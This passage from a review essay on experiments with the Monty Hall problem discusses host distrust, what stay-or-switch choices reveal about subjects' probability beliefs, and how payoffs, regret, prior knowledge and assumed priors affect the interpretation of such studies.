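They care most about the middle row, where the host is evil half the time. They think a good showman would aim for this, since suspense is greatest when neither staying nor switching gives the player an advantage. Each choice then wins with probability 1/2, which is the answer most people give. Seeing another door open is good news for the player because it lowers the chance that the host is evil from 1/2 to 1/4, but switching is still no better than staying. The first door is certain to win if the host is evil and wins one time in three if he is fair, so its chance of winning is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3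 = 1/2.

Enßlin and Westerkamp explain the preference for staying as caution, since the player's estimate of 1/2 may be wrong. If the host is more hostile than the player thinks, or can guess what the player will do, a switcher may lose every time, while staying guarantees a one-in-three chance of winning. They therefore see no contradiction in a player saying 1/2 and still insisting on the first door.

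The argument is coherent and would be good advice for someone playing against Hall, but it is weaker as an explanation of what subjects do. The distrust has to be considerable, since somebody who expects a trick in one game out of four should still switch, and would win half the time by doing so. Enßlin and Westerkamp offer no data, and they concede that people may arrive at 1/2 by ignoring prior probabilities, in which case the agreement with their model could be a coincidence. They also expect people to intuitively discount a promise that the host will always open another door. The Standard version is a fair test of that, and the host's motive did not matter there.

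Mueser and Granberg report that nearly 50% of respondents in an earlier study of the three prisoners problem correctly kept the prisoner's chance at 1/3, whereas only 8% of their own students gave 1/3 for staying in the Standard version of the Monty Hall problem. People may do better with the prisoners because the warden is not an opponent and has no prize to protect. But the story also makes it easy to think that the prisoner's chance cannot have changed, since the warden could always have named somebody, and this may help more than the lack of an opponent.

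### Errors that survive an explicit rule

Friedman's subjects had a clear rule and played for money, but few of them switched at first. Mueser and Granberg, reviewing the earlier experiments, note that Granberg and Brown found about the same low rate of switching with and without payment. They add that higher payments slightly reduced switching in Friedman's data, though higher incentives may help some people.

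Paying subjects for wins does not by itself remove their distrust, because an experimenter who pays for every win has the same reason as a television network to prefer that subjects lose. Repetition works better, because subjects can see for themselves whether the offer always comes. A host who is evil half the time opens another door in only two games out of three, so the chance that he would do so in ten games in a row is under 2%. A subject who has received an offer in all ten rounds of the standard game therefore has little reason to believe in such a host. Even so, the students in the 2018 card experiment who began with the original game were still switching in fewer than four rounds in ten after that much experience.

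Ichikawa and Takeichi (1990), as described by Mueser and Granberg, either told people how the warden in the three prisoners problem would choose a name or had them specify the rule themselves. They concluded that beliefs about the warden's habits did not account for the answers. Wilcox's finding that people can know the likelihoods and still not use them supports this conclusion. Someone who knows that the host is more likely to open door 3 when the prize is behind door 2 understands the host's rule, so the protocol objection does not justify that person's belief that the odds are equal.

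Tor and Bazerman (2003), in *Focusing Failures in Competitive Environments*, analysed subjects' accounts of their own reasoning and found that people concentrated on their own goals and often left out the rules of the game and the other party's decisions. Bazerman and Chugh predict that this will happen even when somebody explains the rules carefully. If distrust were the main cause, subjects would instead be thinking too hard about the host. Neglect of the rules also fits the 48 students who stayed with both of Idson's hosts better than distrust does, since even a wary player has no reason to distrust a host who is bound to open a box.

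Distrust of the host can still explain why some subjects stay when the wording is loose, as in the Ambiguous version, so experimenters who used vos Savant's question as she printed it cannot call every stayer irrational. When the host's rule is explicit, distrust looks like a minor cause.

### Checking an experiment's instructions

A reader of a Monty Hall study should first check whether the host commits, before the first pick, to open a losing door and offer a switch, as Gardner recommended. A description of what the host did in one round doesn't establish that commitment, even if the intended reading seems natural. Idson and colleagues reversed the correct answer mainly by changing "will definitely" to "may" and giving the host a motive.

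Subjects' beliefs can also depend on what they are told about how the prize was placed. Subjects in Idson's experiment read that one of the three boxes held a prize, but not how it got there. Mueser and Granberg's students read that they had no prior knowledge to distinguish the doors. This justifies a prior of 1/3 for each door, but does not show that every student held that prior. It also matters who plays the host, whether that person pays for the wins, and whether anything happens that the rules did not mention. For example, an unannounced offer of money is new evidence, so a subject who reacts to it is not making a mistake.

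On Mueser and Granberg's questionnaire, students could only stick with door 1 or switch to door 2, so a student who thought the two doors equally likely to hide the prize still had to pick one. A decision to stay is therefore hard to interpret without the student's stated probabilities.

The most useful check is a question about the host, such as which door he would have opened if the prize had been behind door 2. A wrong answer would show that the subject was assuming different rules. The question should come after the subject decides whether to switch, because it may affect that decision. In one of the experiments that Saenen and colleagues review, subjects who imagined themselves as the host and read the problem in terms of frequencies switched more often.

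## What a decision to stay or switch reveals about belief

Even a subject who knows and believes the host's rule can only stay or switch, while the belief behind that choice can be any probability from 0 to 1. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage showed how people's choices among bets can reveal the probabilities they assign to events. Their method requires many bets, but a single round of the Monty Hall game supplies only one. Borhani and Green liken a choice to a statistic, which carries less information than the distribution it comes from.

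### One choice, many beliefs

Let p be the probability that the subject gives to the first door once the host has opened another. The remaining closed door then has probability 1 − p. If the prize is the same either way, a subject who cares only about winning stays when p is above 1/2 and switches when p is below it. A decision to stay therefore shows only that p is at least 1/2. The subject could think the two doors are equally likely or be certain of the first. A decision to switch shows that p is at most 1/2, which is consistent with the correct answer of 1/3, the belief that the doors are equally likely, and the belief that the first door cannot win.

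Neither the size of the prize nor the subject's attitude to risk affects this inference. Both choices end in the prize or in nothing, so anyone who wants the prize should take the likelier door. The difficulty is that the best choice depends only on whether p is above or below 1/2. Subjects with p at 0.49 and 0.51 hold almost the same belief but should choose differently, while subjects at 0.51 and 0.99 should choose alike. The most common mistaken belief, that p is 1/2, falls exactly on the dividing line.

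When a person gives each door a probability of exactly 1/2, the argument doesn't predict whether they will stay or switch. The choice then depends on tie-breaking, which is whatever decides between options the person thinks equally good. Borhani and Green's theory allows for ties by letting a person's plan include every option that is as good as the best, so an indifferent person's plan includes both doors. A forced-choice experiment records only one of them, so its record looks the same whether the person was indifferent or had a firm preference.

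*Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas* (Watzek, Whitham and colleagues, 2018) cites a count of 13 studies using standard versions of the problem, in which an average of 85.5% of participants stayed. That is far more than the half expected if people chose at random. But the decisions alone don't show whether most people think the two remaining doors are equally likely to win and stay anyway, or whether many think their first door is more likely to win.

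### One switch rate, many populations

The same ambiguity affects the switch rate of a whole group. Suppose that a share L of the subjects correctly believe that switching wins two times in three, and always switch. The others hold the equal-odds belief and switch with probability s. The switch rate is then

L + (1 − L) × s

An experimenter who observes a rate of 50% has one equation with two unknowns, and very different groups satisfy it.

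| Share with the correct belief (L) | Chance that each of the others switches (s) | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 3/8 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1/6 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

In the first row, nobody has revised their belief correctly, and everybody chooses at random, with equal odds of staying or switching. In the third row, two in five subjects have the right answer, and the others have a strong habit of staying. Recruiting more subjects would make the estimate of the 50% more precise but would not show which row is true.

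The formula implies that L can't be higher than the switch rate if everyone with the correct belief acts on it. A low rate is therefore quite informative. With 14.5% switching, as in the 13 studies, at most about one subject in seven can have held the correct belief and followed it. A high rate is much less informative, because the lower bound on L stays at zero until the rate is higher than tie-breaking could plausibly produce.

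This matters most when an experimenter changes something and the switch rate goes up. Suppose 5% of subjects have the correct belief both before and after the change. If the change makes the other 95% less attached to their first door, so that their chance of switching rises from about 5% to about 47%, the overall rate rises from 10% to 50% even though nobody has learned anything about the odds. Many of the treatments researchers have tried could work this way, and a reader who sees only switch rates can't rule it out.

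Beliefs are even harder to infer from decisions if some subjects think the door they first chose is more likely to have the prize. These subjects always stay, but so do subjects who think the two doors are equally likely and have a strong habit of staying, so decisions alone can't distinguish the two groups.

### Paying more for one kind of win

An experimenter can move the dividing line away from 1/2 by paying unequal prizes. Suppose that a win by staying pays V and a win by switching pays k times V. Staying is then worth p × V on average, and switching is worth (1 − p) × k × V. A subject who wants as much money as possible stays only if

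p ≥ k / (k + 1)

| Payment for a win by switching, relative to staying (k) | Lowest belief in the first door that justifies staying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1.2 | 6/11 (about 0.55) |
| 1.5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 |

A small premium for switching gives subjects who think the two doors are equally likely a reason to switch. If staying can win $10 and switching can win $12, they expect $5 from staying and $6 from switching. A subject who stays anyway either thinks the first door is the better bet or cares about something besides the money. By raising the prize for switching in steps and noting when each subject switches, an experimenter could estimate the probability the subject assigns to the first door, instead of learning only whether it is above or below 1/2.

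A premium on switching makes a decision to stay more informative about belief and a decision to switch less informative. At k = 2, even a subject who gives the first door a probability of 0.6 should switch. To identify subjects with the correct belief, the experimenter has to put the premium on staying. Suppose a win by staying pays $15 and a win by switching pays $10. A subject with the equal-odds belief should stay, expecting $7.50 rather than $5. A subject with the correct belief should switch, expecting $6.67 rather than $5. In the mixture example, the switch rate would now be 0% in the group with no correct believers and 40% in the group with L = 0.4. The staying prize has to be less than twice the switching prize, because at exactly twice, a subject with the correct belief is indifferent.

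When prizes are unequal, attitudes to risk start to matter. Many people value $20 at less than twice what they value $10, and such a person might stay at k = 2 with a p well below 2/3. If a prize's value to the subject grows with the square root of the amount, the bound at k = 2 drops from 0.67 to 0.59. An experimenter can avoid this problem by paying in tickets for a draw with a single prize, because twice as many tickets give twice the chance of winning.

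Regret also makes belief harder to infer from the choice. The subject in the earlier example feels $2 worse about losing a $10 game by switching than by staying. If this subject thinks the odds are equal, they would refuse a premium of less than $2 and so would look like someone with a p of up to 6/11. Changing the stakes could distinguish regret from belief. If the prize rises to $100 and the extra regret stays at $2, a 2% premium is enough to make the regretful subject switch, whereas a subject with no regret and a p of 6/11 still needs 20%. If regret grows in proportion to the prize, the two subjects remain indistinguishable.

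The extra $100 that Mueser and Granberg's imaginary host offered for switching comes close to this design, since a student who is indifferent between the doors should take the money. In the Standard version, the offer raised the switch rate by 24 percentage points even when the host was hostile and students had reason to suspect a trap. So at least about a quarter of those students had only a weak preference for the first door. Announcing the prizes before the first pick would give a cleaner result, because participants couldn't take them as a clue to where the car is.

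### What tips the balance towards staying

Some of the usual explanations for staying concern how much the subject values an outcome, while others concern what the subject believes about the odds. Watzek and colleagues list two of the first kind: the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more because it is theirs, and the tendency to feel worse about a loss after acting than after doing nothing. A subject influenced by either can still believe the odds are equal. The illusion of control is of the second kind. It makes people mistakenly think their own pick is more likely to win because they picked it, which pushes p above 1/2. Saenen and colleagues mention it as a reason to avoid switching even before the host has opened a door. A subject's choice in an ordinary round of the game doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

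The evidence for regret goes beyond what people say they would feel. Gilovich, Medvec and Chen (1995), in *Commission, Omission and Dissonance Reduction*, looked for signs of it in a laboratory version of the game. Subjects picked one of three boxes, only one of which held a grand prize. The experimenter opened one of the other two to reveal a modest prize, and the subjects decided whether to stay or switch. Subjects who switched and won a modest prize later valued it more than subjects who stayed and won the same prize.

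Gilovich and colleagues studied dissonance reduction, in which people ease the discomfort of a bad decision by changing how they see its result. Their finding suggests that losing after switching hurts more than losing after staying, since subjects who had switched did more to ease their discomfort. This is good evidence because it doesn't rely on subjects reporting regret, but it concerns only what happens after the loss. Regret can break a tie between staying and switching only if subjects anticipate it, and a subject who would feel it may not think of it when choosing.

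In *The influence of affect on suboptimal strategy choice*, Efendic and Drace (2015) had 36 students play 60 rounds on a computer. They repeatedly told one group to notice how positive or negative they felt about their choice and to rely on those feelings when making the final one. This group switched significantly less often than the group that played without the instruction. Efendic and Drace attribute the difference to pleasant feelings about staying, a wish to avoid the regret attached to switching, and the difficulty of seeing the puzzle's conditional probabilities.

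Since the instruction contained no information about the doors, the simplest reading is that feelings favour the first door. Alternatively, students who were attending to their feelings may have paid less attention to their results, which favour switching by a wide margin over 60 rounds, and so switched less because they learned less. The experiment recorded decisions but not probability estimates, so it can't show whether the instruction changed students' beliefs, how they broke ties, or both.

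Saenen and colleagues also describe a study by Hirao, Murphy and Masaki that measured brain activity between a choice and its outcome. A slow electrical signal, which researchers associate with emotional anticipation of a result, was larger after subjects stayed than after they switched. The study left out subjects who often switched. Because the signal came after the choice, it can't show what caused the choice.

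### Letting subjects answer that the doors are equal

A simple way to identify subjects who are indifferent between staying and switching is to let them answer that the chances are equal. In *Developmental Trends in Children's Reasoning about the Monty Hall Dilemma*, De Neys and Verschueren (2005) gave the standard problem to 132 pupils in grades 8 to 12 and 253 university students, who could choose to stick, to switch, or to say the chances were equal. About 5% of the university students chose to switch, as did about 10% of the twelve-year-olds in grade 8 and none of the pupils in grades 9 to 12. With age, the equal answer became more common and the stick answer less common.

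De Neys and Verschueren argue that the belief in sticking is more basic than the belief in equal chances, because dividing the chances by the number of doors left takes some computation, which becomes automatic only as children grow up. They think the twelve-year-olds were less tempted by the wrong answers, rather than able to work out the right one. If they are right, switching at that age is weak evidence of belief revision. Also, 10% of one school year is a small number of children.

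In a later experiment by the same researchers, from 2006, 86% of participants answered that the doors were equally likely to win, according to Watzek and colleagues. Combined with the other figures, this gives a rough idea of how strongly people who see the doors as equal favor staying. If 5% think switching is better, 86% think the doors are equal and the remaining 9% think staying is better, only about one in nine of those who think the doors are equal would have to switch to produce the 14.5% switch rate typical of forced-choice studies. The estimate is crude because the figures come from different samples, but only a large error would bring it close to one in two. It also suggests that most people who stay in a forced choice do not think staying is more likely to win.

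The third answer may also help explain conflicting findings about working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. According to Saenen and colleagues, De Neys and Verschueren found that students with more working memory switched more often, and that students who had to do another task at the same time switched less often. Stibel, Dror and Ben-Zeev found that a memory task made switching more common. Saenen and colleagues attribute the conflict to the method, since Stibel's participants answered an internet survey and did not do the memory task while solving the problem. But the answer formats also differed. Stibel's participants could only stay or switch, so some of the additional switchers may have been indifferent people who chose to switch instead of stay. Indifferent students in De Neys and Verschueren's study could give the third answer, so a student who chose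 to switch was much more likely to think switching was better.

The "equal" answer is a statement about chances, offered alongside two decisions, and nobody can play it for money. Someone who thinks the doors are equally likely to win and would keep the first one can honestly tick either "equal" or "stick". The opposite mistake is to offer decisions as answers to a question about chances. In *The Monty Hall Problem*, Fuentes-Alburquenque (2025) asked postgraduate students, before and after a class on probability, which option had the better chance of winning and what they would do. Wolff (2025), who reviewed the paper, welcomed the distinction between the two questions, but Hoffrage (2025), another reviewer, objected that both had the same answer options. Fuentes-Alburquenque reported that 27 of the 47 respondents believed the first door had the greater chance, although they had only ticked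 "keep the first door".

Hoffrage adds that someone who believes switching is better might still stay if they would regret one mistake more than the other. In that case, staying wouldn't even show that a person's p is at least 1/2. By the earlier arithmetic, someone who believes switching wins with probability 2/3 would stay only if the regret were worth more than the prize itself. But with an imaginary car and no money at stake, it is hard to say what the prize is worth to a respondent.

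### Switching because the puzzle is familiar

A subject may also switch because they remember that switching is the answer. Their choice then accurately reflects their belief that switching is better, but it doesn't show that they reached that belief by working out what the opened door implies. This matters more as the puzzle becomes more famous.

To measure this problem, Kaivanto, Kroll and Zabinski (2014), in *Bias-trigger manipulation and task-form understanding in Monty Hall*, changed the game so that the remembered answer was wrong. They recruited 71 students on quantitative degree courses at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, all of whom had taken at least one course in mathematics or statistics. Each student played four card games on a computer and received €10 for winning one game drawn at random. A questionnaire then asked for the probabilities in each game and whether the student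 had recognised any of the games. Forty-nine of the students knew the Monty Hall problem.

The baseline game was the usual one, with three cards in place of doors. In the "choose two" game, the student picked two cards, the computer turned over a losing card from those two, and the student could keep the other or switch to the card they hadn't picked. The two picked cards include the winner two times in three, and they always include a loser for the computer to turn over. The student should therefore stay, because the picked card left face down wins two times in three.

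Another game removed the attachment to a first pick by giving the student a claim to a card in an unknown position. The computer set one card aside and turned over a loser from the other two. The student could keep the claim, take the card set aside or take the remaining face-down card, which again won two times in three. The last game tested basic understanding. Every face-down card was equally likely to win, and switching meant trading the claim for one of them.

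| Game | Correct choice among the 49 who knew the puzzle | Correct choice among the 22 who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96% | 41% |
| Choose two | 57% | 73% |
| No first pick | 71% | 55% |
| Basic check | 94% | 86% |

Of the 49 students who knew the puzzle, 47 chose correctly in the standard game, but only 28 did in an altered game where they had to choose two cards. At least 19 of them (39%) therefore got the standard game right and the altered one wrong. Kaivanto and colleagues take 39% as the minimum share who knew the rule "switch" but could not apply the reasoning behind it. The true share may be higher because staying with the first pick is correct in the altered game, so some of the 28 may have stayed out of habit. The share of these students whose stated probabilities favoured the right choice also fell, from 94% in the standard game to 50% in the altered one.

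Tie-breaking can also make a change in the game appear to improve people's reasoning when a researcher looks only at their choices. Among the 22 students who didn't know the puzzle, the success rate rose from 41% to 73% when staying became correct. But just over half of them gave the two cards equal chances in both games, and only about 19% gave probabilities that favoured staying in the altered one. Most of the correct choices came from students who rated the cards equally likely and happened to choose the right one. With 22 students, the rise is also of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.046, or 0.058 after Kaivanto and colleagues correct for multiple tests).

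In the standard game, 79% of the 71 students switched. An experimenter who hadn't asked whether they recognized the puzzle might have credited them with an unusual grasp of probability. Their training perhaps helped a little, since 41% of those new to the puzzle switched, compared with the usual 10% to 13% in one-shot experiments. But only 15% of the newcomers gave the correct probabilities.

The obvious precaution is to screen participants for prior knowledge of the problem. The plan for *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang*, a repeat of a 2003 experiment, includes this check because its hypothesis concerns only people who don't know the problem. Krauss and Wang used the explanations of people who switched to sort them into those who could justify the choice, those who had the right intuition, and those who switched at random. Screening relies on people's memory and honesty, and someone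 may have picked up the advice to switch without remembering where. Adding a round of the choose-two game tests for this directly, since a subject who switches in both games is following a rule and one who stays in both may only be keeping their first pick.

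## Assuming the prior and inferring the posterior from choices

A subject who cares only about winning and decides to stay must give the first door a posterior of at least 1/2. To call that posterior a mistake, an experimenter also has to know what the subject believed before the host opened a door. Most experimenters describe three identical doors, assume that every subject therefore holds a prior of 1/3 for each, and infer only the posterior from the choice. Borhani and Green call this a hybrid approach and give Granberg and Brown's experiment and Friedman's as examples.

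They think it is inconsistent to assume the prior but infer the posterior from choices. Researchers infer beliefs from choices because people may be unable to put a precise number on what they believe, or unwilling to report it truthfully. If those are good reasons to distrust a stated posterior, they are also reasons to doubt that subjects hold the prior the instructions imply. Shimojo and Ichikawa, who asked for probabilities instead of observing choices, also assumed the prior.

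The assumed prior matters a lot. A subject with a hunch might give the first pick a prior of 1/2 and the other doors 1/4 each. If the host chooses at random when he could open either of the other doors, this subject is right to give the first pick a posterior of 1/2 whichever door he opens. But the subject's choices would look exactly like those of someone who began at 1/3 and ignored the host's rule, and an experimenter using the hybrid method would count both as failures of reasoning.

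### The fact and the way the player learned it

Borhani and Green trace the usual error to what people treat as their evidence. When the host opens door 3, the player learns that the prize is not there and that the host chose to show that door. These are different pieces of information because the host does not open door 3 in every game where the prize is elsewhere.

If the player picks door 1 in 600 games, the prize is not behind door 3 in about 400 of them. It is behind door 1 in about 200 of those, so door 1 has a 1/2 chance of hiding the prize given only that door 3 does not. But the host opens door 3 in only about 300 games, and the prize is behind door 1 in about 100 of those, so the chance is 1/3 given that the host opened door 3. The second count leaves out the roughly 100 games in which the prize was behind door 1 and the host opened door 2.

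Borhani and Green call reasoning from the 400 games heuristic and reasoning from the 300 sound. Both kinds of reasoner apply Bayes' rule correctly, but to different events. The sound version follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who treated what a person knows as a matter of chance. The player could have ended up seeing either door 2 or door 3 open, and has to consider how likely each was before the game.

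Conditioning only on the fact that the prize is not behind door 3 means assuming that the host would have opened door 3 whenever the prize was not behind it. A person who does this may know the host's rule but not use it, because ruling out a door involves no likelihoods. That fits what Wilcox calls likelihood neglect, as distinct from likelihood unawareness, in which people don't know how probable each opening was. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from choices, since both lead people to equal odds.

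### When crossing out a door is harmless

Eliminating the possibilities that the evidence excludes sometimes gives the right answer. Borhani and Green sort situations into three types according to whether an observer could ever show that this method had given a wrong answer. Three small games illustrate the types.

| What the host does | What the player can learn | Is an answer of 1/2 a sign of bias? |
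|---|---|---|
| Says truthfully whether the prize is behind door 3 | "Door 3" or "not door 3" | Never |
| Opens a losing door before the player has picked one | "Not door 1", "not door 2" or "not door 3" | It depends on what the player believes about the host's habits |
| Opens a losing door other than door 1, which the player has picked | "Not door 2" or "not door 3" | Yes, if the player began at 1/3 and would answer 1/2 either way |

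In the game with the truthful answer, the prize's location determines the reply. The player hears "not door 3" whenever that is true, so the heuristic and sound reasoning must give the same answer.

A player's answer is harder to judge when the host opens a losing door before any pick. If the host chooses at random between the two losing doors, a player who sees door 3 open should give doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. But if he always opens door 3 when the prize is behind door 1, door 1 when it is behind door 2, and door 2 when it is behind door 3, the player should give door 1 a probability of 1. An experimenter who doesn't know which rule the player expects the host to follow can't tell whether the player has made a mistake.

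Borhani and Green use a condition they call balancedness to test whether the crossing-out answers could ever all be sound. A situation is balanced if every possible piece of evidence can be given a weight above 0 and no greater than 1 so that, for each place the prize could be, the weights of all the evidence consistent with that place add up to 1.

The weight of a piece of evidence is the chance that the player receives it when it is true. It must be the same for every location that the evidence leaves open, because otherwise the evidence would favour some of them over others. For each location, the weights of the pieces of evidence that are true there must add up to 1, because the player always receives one of them.

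In the game with no first pick, giving each of the three messages a weight of 1/2 works. If the prize is behind door 1, the host can show "not door 2" or "not door 3", and the weights of those two messages add up to 1. The same holds for the other doors.

Once the player has picked door 1, no weights work. If the prize is behind door 2, the host can only show "not door 3", so that message needs a weight of 1. If the prize is behind door 3, "not door 2" needs a weight of 1 for the same reason. But door 1 is consistent with both messages, so its weights add up to 2 instead of 1. The broken fuel gauge from the basic experiment has the same problem, because a tank in the middle range is consistent with both "Full" and "Empty", while a nearly empty tank is consistent only with "Empty".

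Borhani and Green prove that a situation is balanced exactly when some set of sound beliefs would justify all the crossing-out answers. Balance therefore shows only that the answers could be justified. If we don't know what the person believes about how the evidence arises, we can be sure the answers are justified only when the possible messages never overlap, as in the game with the truthful answer.

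### Why 1/2 either way cannot come from 1/3

In the standard game, the player knows beforehand that the host will open either door 2 or door 3. The prior of door 1 must therefore be the average of its two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each opening is:

prior of door 1 = (chance that door 3 opens × posterior if it does) + (chance that door 2 opens × posterior if it does)

If the host opens door 3 three times in four when he has a choice, the probability that the car is behind the contestant's original door, averaged over the two doors he might open, is 7/12 × 3/7 + 5/12 × 1/5 = 1/3.

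A subject who would put door 1 at 1/2 whichever door the host opened must have had a prior of 1/2 for door 1, because any weighted average of 1/2 and 1/2 is 1/2. The host's habit affects only the weights, so it makes no difference here. In 600 games, the subject's two answers together imply that the prize is behind door 1 in 300, while a prior of 1/3 implies 200. The formula q/(1 + q), which assumes a prior of 1/3, puts door 1 at 1/2 after door 3 opens only if q = 1. Door 1 is then at 0 if door 2 opens, so no value of q gives 1/2 in both cases.

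The argument applies to choices too. If a subject cares only about winning and would stay whichever door the host opened, both posteriors for the subject's own door are at least 1/2, so the prior must have been at least 1/2 as well. If the prior is 1/3, switching must be the better bet after at least one of the openings.

Borhani and Green prove their result about the door game without assuming any probabilities. Their imaginary subject thinks all three doors equally good bets at the start. After door 3 opens, the subject thinks doors 1 and 2 equally good, and after door 2 opens, doors 1 and 3. If door 3 opens, a bet on door 1 is better than a bet on door 3, which has lost. If door 2 opens, the subject thinks those two bets equally good. The bet on door 1 should therefore seem better at the start, but the subject thinks the two bets equally good then too. No sound reasoner could have these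 preferences, even one who expected a biased host or preferred winning at a particular door. Someone who starts with 1/3 for each door and simply rules out the opened one would have exactly these preferences.

### Beliefs that make 1/2 coherent

The argument needs each subject's answers for both doors the host might open, and a one-shot experiment collects only one. A subject who sees door 3 open and says 1/2 may have started at 1/3 and assumed that the host opens door 3 whenever he can. To be consistent, that subject would have to be certain that switching wins if the host opens door 2 instead. All of Mueser and Granberg's students read that the host had opened door 3, so their answers can't rule this out. But it would be an odd coincidence if so many people expected the host to favour the door he then opened. Specifying the warden's habits in the prisoners problem also did not explain people's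 answers there.

An experimenter can test for the coincidence without asking any subject two questions, by having the host open door 2 for a random half of the subjects and door 3 for the rest. A subject who starts at 1/3 cannot coherently answer 1/2 in both cases, whatever they believe about the host's preference between losing doors. If 80% of each group answer 1/2, at least 60% of subjects would have given that answer whichever door the host opened.

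The argument has a bigger problem if the host might reveal the prize, because the average then has a third term. A blind host exposes the prize in a third of games, and the probability of door 1 falls to 0. In the rest, it rises to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, so a subject can start at 1/3 and correctly say 1/2 after the host opens either door and shows no prize. In Borhani and Green's terms, the player could now also learn "the prize is behind door 2" or "the prize is behind door 3", and a weight of 1/2 on each of the four messages restores the balance.

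The suspicion has to be strong, though. Let r be the chance, as the subject sees it, that the host exposes the prize. The posterior of door 1, averaged over the games in which a losing door opens, is then

(1/3) / (1 − r)

The probability that the player's first door hides the car is 2/5 if r is 1/6 and reaches 1/2 only if r is 1/3. Enßlin and Westerkamp's host, who is evil half the time, meets the same condition in a different way, because he ends a third of all games by opening the player's own losing door. A subject who expects an otherwise rule-bound host to slip rarely should answer only slightly more than 1/3.

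### Choices that count before the host acts

Borhani and Green propose that subjects make choices both before and after the evidence, so that the earlier choices reveal the prior. They show that choices made only after the evidence can never prove that a subject revised their beliefs incorrectly, because the beliefs they started with are unknown. A subject who stays when door 3 opens and switches when door 2 opens might value a win more at whichever door they chose in each case. Even if we assume all wins are worth the same, a subject who always stays might have started with a prior of 1/2 or more on their first door.

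In the ordinary game, subjects make their first pick before the host opens a door, but the pick doesn't reveal their prior, because they can switch later. A player who intends to stay should pick the door that seems most likely to hide the prize, whereas a player who intends to switch should pick the least likely one. So a subject who picks door 1 may think it the most likely of the three or the least likely.

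To reveal the prior, the early choice has to be a bet that could be final. One possible design, in the spirit of Ramsey and Savage, would run as follows:

1. A die decides which door is the player's, so that nobody has a pick of their own to defend.
2. Before any door opens, the subject chooses between a prize if the player's door wins and the same prize for drawing a red ball from a bag of 100. The experimenter varies the number of red balls. The number at which the subject changes from the door to the bag shows the prior.
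3. The subject makes the same choices for the case in which door 3 opens, and again for the case in which door 2 opens.
4. The host opens a door, and the experimenter pays out on one of the choices that apply, drawn at random.

The experimenter then has three numbers for the player's door, here door 1, and can check whether the prior lies between the posteriors.

| Door 1 before any opening | If door 3 opens | If door 2 opens | Interpretation |
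|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Standard answer |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | Sound, for a host who opens door 3 whenever he can |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Sound, from a prior the experimenter did not intend |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unsound, unless the subject thinks the host might expose the prize |

In the ordinary experiment, most subjects who fit the last three rows would look alike. One drawback of this design is that asking about both openings draws attention to the host's options, which may itself improve people's reasoning. Subjects may also dislike giving up the door for the bag, which would raise all three numbers. But if that dislike is equally strong before and after the opening, a gap between the prior and the posteriors would still show up.

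Choices remain less informative than probabilities even in a complete design. Borhani and Green show this by turning the fuel gauge into a betting problem. A driver bets on whether the tank is nearly empty, in the middle range or nearly full, and chooses the middle range before looking, after seeing "Empty" and after seeing "Full". Crossing out leads to these bets if the prior chances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. But a sound reasoner who was 80% sure of the middle range from the start would bet the same way, so the bets can't show whether the driver is crossing out. The door game can expose the error because its three options start equally likely, so a strong prior can't explain the subject's choices.

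Choices can also prove that someone is not merely crossing out possibilities. Borhani and Green add a third reading, "Half", to the gauge and offer a bet that wins $10 if the tank is in the middle range and loses $10 otherwise. The driver gives the middle range a prior of 0.6 and expects the gauge to show "Half" in most of those cases. This driver accepts the bet before looking at the gauge and after seeing "Half", but declines it after seeing "Empty". A tank in the middle range would probably have shown "Half", so "Empty" lowers the chance of the middle range to 1/3. Merely crossing out the full tank would have raised it to 3/4. Borhani and Green prove that nobody who only crosses out possibilities could make these three decisions, whatever their prior.

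### Whether subjects hold the intended prior

Researchers have rarely checked this, according to Tubau and colleagues. Most of what they report comes from Tubau's own studies, which used a card game for two people. In the version described in Maja's *Process of explanation and representation in a counterintuitive problem of probabilities* (2009), there are three cards, one of which is the ace. Mary takes one without looking at it, and John keeps the other two. John must look at his cards and show Mary one that isn't the ace. Before he does, Mary has the ace with probability 1/3 and John has it with probability 2/3.

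Only about half of the undergraduates said that John's two cards had a 2 in 3 chance of including the ace, and a common wrong answer was 1 in 2. Only 25% correctly answered that it was certain that at least one of the two was not the ace. Tubau and colleagues think that people find the prior for a single card easy, because there are three cards and one ace, but have trouble when they have to think about the pair.

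A student who gives the pair a 1/2 chance may also give Mary's card 1/2. That isn't the intended prior, but it makes 1/2 a sound answer after John shows a card. If the student instead gives Mary's card 1/3, the chances add up to only 5/6, and there is no coherent prior for the experimenter to assume. The second case seems more likely, since so many people get the single card right. It is also possible that these students understood the game but had trouble with the question.

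Knowing the initial chances is associated with solving the puzzle. Saenen and colleagues cite Tubau's finding that people who could express these chances were more likely to solve it. Maja asked students to explain their answers, and those who pointed out that John always has two cards were among the most likely to answer the later questions correctly. Neither result shows that a weak grasp of the prior causes the mistake, because someone good with fractions would do better at both identifying the initial chances and solving the puzzle.

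Choices between one door and two give evidence about people's priors without asking them to state fractions. Tubau and colleagues describe an experiment in which subjects chose between their first door and both of the others, with no door opened. Over ten rounds they took the two doors 58% of the time, compared with a switch rate of 41% in the standard game. Anyone who held the intended prior and wanted to win would have taken the two doors every time, but 40% of the subjects did so in fewer than half of the rounds. They may have thought their own door was as good as the other two together, or been so attached to it that they gave up half their chance of winning.

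Subjects did much better in the card experiment by James and colleagues, switching in 78% to 87% of rounds when the offer explicitly included both of the other places. The explicit wording probably helped. Judging by these choices, no more than about a fifth of decisions could reflect a prior of 1/2 or more for the first card.

A false prior seems to be an incomplete explanation, at best, of why most people stay. In Tubau's figures, half of the students missed the 2/3. Even if all of them gave the first card a prior of 1/2, and so had nothing to lose by staying, the other half held the intended prior. In the 13 standard studies that Watzek and colleagues cite, 85.5% of participants stayed. If the same were true of priors in those studies, at least about 35% of participants stayed despite holding the intended prior. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples.

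### Games with unequal priors

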